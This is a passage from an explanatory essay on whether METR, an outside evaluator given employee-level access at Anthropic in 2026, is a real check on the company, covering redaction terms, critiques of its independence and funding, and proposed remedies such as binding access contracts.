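Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers see only the reviews the company allows. If an evaluator writes ten reviews, six of them favourable, and the company blocks two of the four critical ones, readers see six favourable reviews out of eight, or 75% instead of 60%. There is no sign that Anthropic ever blocked a review, but an evaluator that knows a company can do so may also soften its criticism without being asked.

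In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. In October, the company made an announcement about independent evaluators. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight and transparency.

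METR set out its own approach to transparency the same month. In the work it published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. The terms still vary from one publication to another:

| METR's publication | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
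| Review of the section on misaligned models, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could block publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of the acceleration, 5 November | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report | Could redact non-public information, which METR could disclose |
| Summary of the tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Access to the model and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final text |

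METR stated these terms at the top of each publication, so readers can take them into account. The third arrangement protects least against subtle changes, because readers can see a redaction but not an edited sentence. METR wrote this summary for Anthropic's own document about the model, which may explain the arrangement. The summary refers readers to the assessment of 5 November for a broader picture.

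### Is METR a real check on Anthropic?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom some banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that those supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while METR works inside Anthropic only with the company's permission, which Anthropic could withdraw if METR became too troublesome.

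Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with comparable ties to a client would probably have to turn down the audit.

METR's funding is another part of the case. METR accepts no cash from AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. That programme got money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. Finally, METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR could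 examine only a small part of what the company does.

METR's published work answers some of this. In May, METR said publicly that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating. In November, it found that the company might have missed its own warning, five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions in that assessment and used the free model access mostly to analyse data. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, which gave outsiders far more information than they would otherwise have had.

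A sceptic could reply that METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating in all four of the reviews that began this section and criticised only how Anthropic had reached it. An honest evaluator would do this if the company's ratings were correct, but so would an evaluator who was willing to criticise details and reluctant to challenge the main result. We can't tell which explanation is right by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, because a risk can be much higher than "very low" and still not lead to one for years.

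The funding trail is long and indirect, and is weak evidence of how METR's staff reason. The social ties are more serious, because people find it hard to accuse their friends of recklessness, and disclosing the ties doesn't remove them. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would cost little given the importance of the question.

Anthropic's power to end METR's access is the most serious weakness, and METR can't fix it by being more careful. The EU's yearly platform audits don't have this weakness, because the law requires them. Anthropic could partly fix it by signing a contract that guarantees an evaluator access for several years and limits the grounds for ending it. Gyges similarly suggests an agreement that gives a real auditor enforceable powers.

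METR asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, and called those tests informal pilots. Its 2026 investigation at Anthropic went much further, but METR was still working at the company's invitation. It can give the public a well-informed second opinion, and has already caught a miscounted survey answer and a misleadingly cautious "less than two". However, METR can't compel Anthropic to show it anything or to act on what it finds.
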